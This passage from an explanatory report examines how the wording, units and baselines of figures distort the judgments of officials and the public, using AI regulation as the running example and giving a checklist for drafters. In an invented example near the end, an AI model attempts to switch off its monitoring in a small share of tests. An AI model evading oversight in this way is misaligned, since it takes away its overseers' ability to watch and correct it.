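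The researchers ran the study five times with small changes. In the largest round, with 655 managers, those who read the satisfied share rated the facilities' director 69 out of 100, and those who read the dissatisfied share rated the director 60. Both groups proposed raising the next year's budget by almost the same amount, 17.5 to 18.7 per cent. In all five rounds the wording changed the ratings but had no detectable effect on budgets or on the effort managers said they would make.

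Belardinelli's team suggests that managers think more carefully when planning ahead than when evaluating the past. Alternatively, opposite reactions may have cancelled out, since a poor satisfaction score gives one manager a reason to spend more on repairs and another a reason to cut funding. Under either explanation, a test that recorded only opinions would have overstated the effect on decisions. Caution is also needed because only 5 to 8 per cent of the managers invited took part.

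Other tasks in the 2018 study did change what people said they would do. Public workers choosing a supplier of hot meals for 275 pensioners said they would spend 44 per cent of their working time on the task when the pensioners were 14 per cent of all recipients, and 54 per cent when the pensioners were 92 per cent. Belardinelli notes that this could be sensible for someone who wants the support of most of the people a service reaches. A rule that covers 12 AI developers may likewise get more attention if it is described as covering "12 of 13" rather than "12 of 80".

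The same workers also set a maximum time for answering citizens' emails. Those who first considered whether it should be above or below 2 days gave 32 days on average, and those who first considered whether it should be above or below 90 days gave 54. If deadlines for AI incident reports work the same way, a committee will choose a longer deadline when its briefing opens with California's 15 days than when it opens with New York's 72 hours.

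Researchers who study these effects also make mistakes when they report them. The thesis describes public workers who read the positive wording of the flood problem as "17.92 times more likely" to choose the certain option. That figure is a ratio of odds. The shares were 83 and 21 per cent, so they were about four times as likely. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* (2018), a summary of the DfID study, describes staff as "45% more likely" to take the gamble under the "die" wording. The 45 is a difference in percentage points. A 45 per cent rise from 22 per cent would give 32 per cent, but 65 per cent took the gamble.

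### Readers who are good with numbers

Skill with numbers does not reliably protect readers from these effects. It did not protect them from the 1-in-X effect, and Cadario found that it may make people more prone to the unit effect, possibly because numerate people pay more attention to the digits, while others skip the figure and go by something else.

Numeracy did help the staff in Banuri and colleagues' study with a different task. They saw a table from an invented study, showing how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. The groups differed in size, so comparing the raw counts gave the wrong answer. For example, if 200 of 300 patients improved with the cream and 90 of 100 improved without it, the cream did worse, because 67 per cent improved with it and 90 per cent without. Of the staff, 65 per cent read the table correctly. Economics graduates and people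 who scored well on a short reasoning test did better.

When the same counts described minimum wages and the incomes of the poor, only 45 per cent answered correctly, fewer than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People with strong views on inequality were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the table correctly when it contradicted those views. Readers of a table on whether an AI law reduced incidents would probably have strong views too.

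Numerate readers seem to do better when they can see that they need to calculate. "200 people will be saved" and "31 days" look complete, so nothing prompts readers to work out the equivalent figure.

### What reduced the effects

Several of these studies included a possible remedy.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that a survey allowed only two answers, "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" | 600 Italian public workers | The gap in willingness to buy school software fell from 36 points to 19 |
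| The same statement | 68 Italian managers | The gap in ratings remained |
| Asking for written reasons | 83 Italian managers | The gap in ratings remained, at about 12 points |
| Wording meant to make people feel accountable | 154 MPs | No clear change in how many chose the gamble |
| Discussion in pairs | 78 DfID economists | 12 per cent better at reading the table, no change in the framing effect |

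According to the World Bank, discussion also removed the economists' tendency to keep funding a failing project because of money already spent. Banuri and colleagues suspect that talking helps when a problem has a right answer that one partner can show the other, and the disease problem has no such answer. The economists were answering the same questions for the second time that day, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

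The design suggests another reason why discussion did not change the framing effect. Banuri's team paired people who had read the same wording, so neither partner could tell the other that "4,000 saved" was also "8,000 dead". The Italian managers who wrote out their reasons had also seen only one version. Thinking harder about one version of a figure seems to help little, but seeing a second version sometimes helps. In the earlier experiments on units, showing both units removed the bias in one case but not in another.

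Official advice mostly concerns procedures, principles or vocabulary. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments, recommends outside reviewers who "stress test the assumptions, evidence and quality of the decision making". The World Bank's summary suggests a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against a plan. Britain's civil service code requires objectivity and impartiality, but a drafter cannot use those principles to choose between writing 3 days and 72 hours. The American intelligence scale is more specific, but it covers only words for probabilities, not units, denominators or baselines.

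Assigning one reviewer to rewrite each important figure in another form could fill that gap. None of the experiments here tested this, and the pairs at DfID are weak evidence against it because nobody in a pair had a second version of the figure to offer.

### When software reads the briefing

Software may also process a briefing or an incident report before a person sees it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, an AI model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. The 41,500 responses they collected included 2,000 on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, half of them in a version the researchers had edited to make it less familiar.

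In the original problem, Jev chose the certain option every time under the "gain" wording and 97 per cent of the time under the "loss" wording, so the wording barely changed its choices. But the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by about 34 percentage points. In the edited version, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, so a user could not correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

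These shifts matter when software acts on a cut-off. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80 per cent. If a change of wording moves the figure from 83 to 77 per cent, the request goes to a person, although the model still prefers the same option. An office that sorted AI incident reports this way could escalate or file a report depending on how the company phrased it.

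The "confidence" that Jev returns is a further trap for readers. With two options, it is twice the higher probability minus one:

confidence = 2 × 60% − 100% = 20%

A confidence of 20 per cent means that the model gives its preferred option a 60 per cent chance. In the original problem, average confidence fell from about 90 per cent with the gain wording to between 16 and 25 per cent with the loss wording.

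The study covers only one model and two versions of the problem, neither of which contained an AI figure. It still suggests that an agency using such software could, as an easy precaution, run both wordings of a report through it and compare the probabilities as well as the answers.

### Checking one figure

A drafter can do the first four steps of this procedure at a desk.

1. **Name the parts.** Write down the numerator, the denominator, the period and the baseline. The denominator may not be the obvious one, as with the 59 per cent "hallucination rate". If a part is missing, find it or tell the reader that nobody knows it.
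2. **Recompute the figure in two other units.** Shen and Urminsky (2013) point out that a number means nothing without its unit, and that readers should in effect multiply the two. If the figure seems alarming in hours and dull in days, the unit is producing the alarm. One of the conversions should be to an everyday quantity, such as litres per person per day, because that also exposes errors of a factor of 1,000.
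3. **Give the relative and absolute differences together.** "Five times as high, from 2 to 10 per cent" takes six more words than "five times as high" and lets readers work out the gap.
4. **Remove any comparison that fails on severity or period.** A comparison that differs in other ways, such as whether people chose the risk, can stay if the text mentions the difference.
5. **Test two versions on randomly assigned readers.** This is worth the trouble only for a figure that many people will repeat or that a decision depends on.

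### A simple test of two versions

Suppose a briefing will report how much AI helped novices with difficult biology questions, with accuracy rising from 5 to 17 per cent. The writer can describe the same result in terms of success or failure:

- Version A: "With AI, novices got 17 in 100 questions right, up from 5."
- Version B: "With AI, novices got 83 in 100 questions wrong, down from 95."
- Version C: both sentences.

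Each reader should see one version, chosen at random, and then answer three questions:

- **An estimate:** "Out of 1,000 questions, how many more would novices get right with AI?" The correct answer is 120.
- **A choice:** "Would you require AI companies to screen biology questions, at a cost of $20 million a year?"
- **A rating of concern,** from 1 to 7.

The estimate shows whether readers understood the figure, and the choice shows whether the wording would affect a decision. Concern is worth recording, but it has no correct level. The Italian managers' ratings changed while their budgets did not, which is a reason not to rely on it. A test of units can have more than two versions. Pleshcheva's *Metric and Scale Effects in Willingness to Pay for Environmental Benefits* compares car emissions in kilograms per kilometre, grams per kilometre and grams per 100 kilometres.

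A wording distorts a figure if it moves readers' estimates away from the true value. When the versions are equivalent, as here, a difference in readers' choices is also a sign of distortion, and the writer should prefer the version that leads to more accurate estimates. If one version adds information, such as the accuracy of experts, a difference in choices is distortion only if readers' estimates get worse.

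The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For shares p₁ and p₂ choosing "yes" in two groups, this formula gives the size of each group needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

readers per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share choosing "yes" | Gap | Readers per version |
|---|---|---|
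| 65% and 35% | 30 points | about 40 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | about 390 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | about 1,570 |

Few offices can recruit 390 officials for each version. Members of the public are a reasonable substitute, since the gap among citizens in Sheffer and colleagues' study was close to the gap among MPs. The main risk is that a test on the public could overstate officials' misunderstanding of technical units such as FLOP, because officials know the subject better.

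### Informing people or mobilising them

Some writers choose a frame because it moves people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners for AI regulation should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. They say people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers that nobody has experienced. They tested messages on 1,063 members of the public. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

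Trippenbach and colleagues base their case on how democracies set priorities. Polls find that around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI, but the public still ranks AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When few voters care strongly about an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over the outcome. The group expects concern about jobs and children to create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

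Campaigners can follow this advice without saying anything false. Lost jobs and harm to children are serious in their own right, and every speaker has to choose a subject. People also learn nothing from an exact probability of extinction if they ignore it.

The advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they still recommend stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". By the standard used above, this is distortion because it moves people's estimates away from the truth.

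The support also might not carry over to other policies. A parent who wants chatbots to protect children may have no interest in a limit on training compute, or may oppose one. If a legislator cites that parent's signature as support for a compute limit, the campaign has misrepresented what the parent asked for. The message test measured how well themes might mobilise people, not which laws they would then accept.

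Officials have less freedom than campaigners in how they word a figure. Banuri and colleagues note that the British civil service code requires honesty and objectivity, and that elected politicians depend on professional staff to turn evidence into options. A civil servant who picks the wording that makes a minister choose the riskier option has in effect made the decision. A briefing for a minister should therefore give both wordings of an important figure, even when the drafter is sure which option is right.

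Campaigners can fairly choose which harm to talk about, but their figures should pass the same checks as officials' figures. A story about one death can include how many cases investigators have confirmed and how many people use the product. That may make the campaign less persuasive, but it lets readers judge how common the harm is.

### One paragraph, before and after

This invented paragraph has four misleading figures, although all of its arithmetic is correct:

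> Reports of serious AI incidents rose 300 per cent last year. The newest model tried to switch off its monitoring in 1 of every 200 tests, which makes it 150,000 times as dangerous as a flight. Complying with the Bill would cost the industry £40 million.

The file behind the 150,000 figure contains the missing facts. The figure is a 1 in 200 chance divided by the 1 in 30 million chance of dying on a flight.

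| Figure | What the paragraph leaves out | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 per cent | Reports rose from 4 to 16 while the number of companies reporting rose from 2 to 8 | Two reports per company in both years |
| 1 in 200 | The researchers designed the tests to tempt the model, and the previous model tried in 4 of 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 compared with 4 in 1,000, a difference that could be chance |
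| 150,000 times | One side is an attempt in a test, and the other is a death | Removed |
| £40 million | The sum covers eight companies for ten years, and each has revenue above £500 million a year | £500,000 per company per year, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue |

The rewritten paragraph is longer and less dramatic:

> Eight companies reported 16 serious AI incidents last year. Two companies reported 4 the year before, so the average stayed at two per company. The newest model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5 of 1,000 test runs designed to elicit this behaviour, compared with 4 of 1,000 for the previous model. That difference could be due to chance, and the tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Complying with the Bill would cost each of the eight companies about £500,000 a year for ten years, which is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue.
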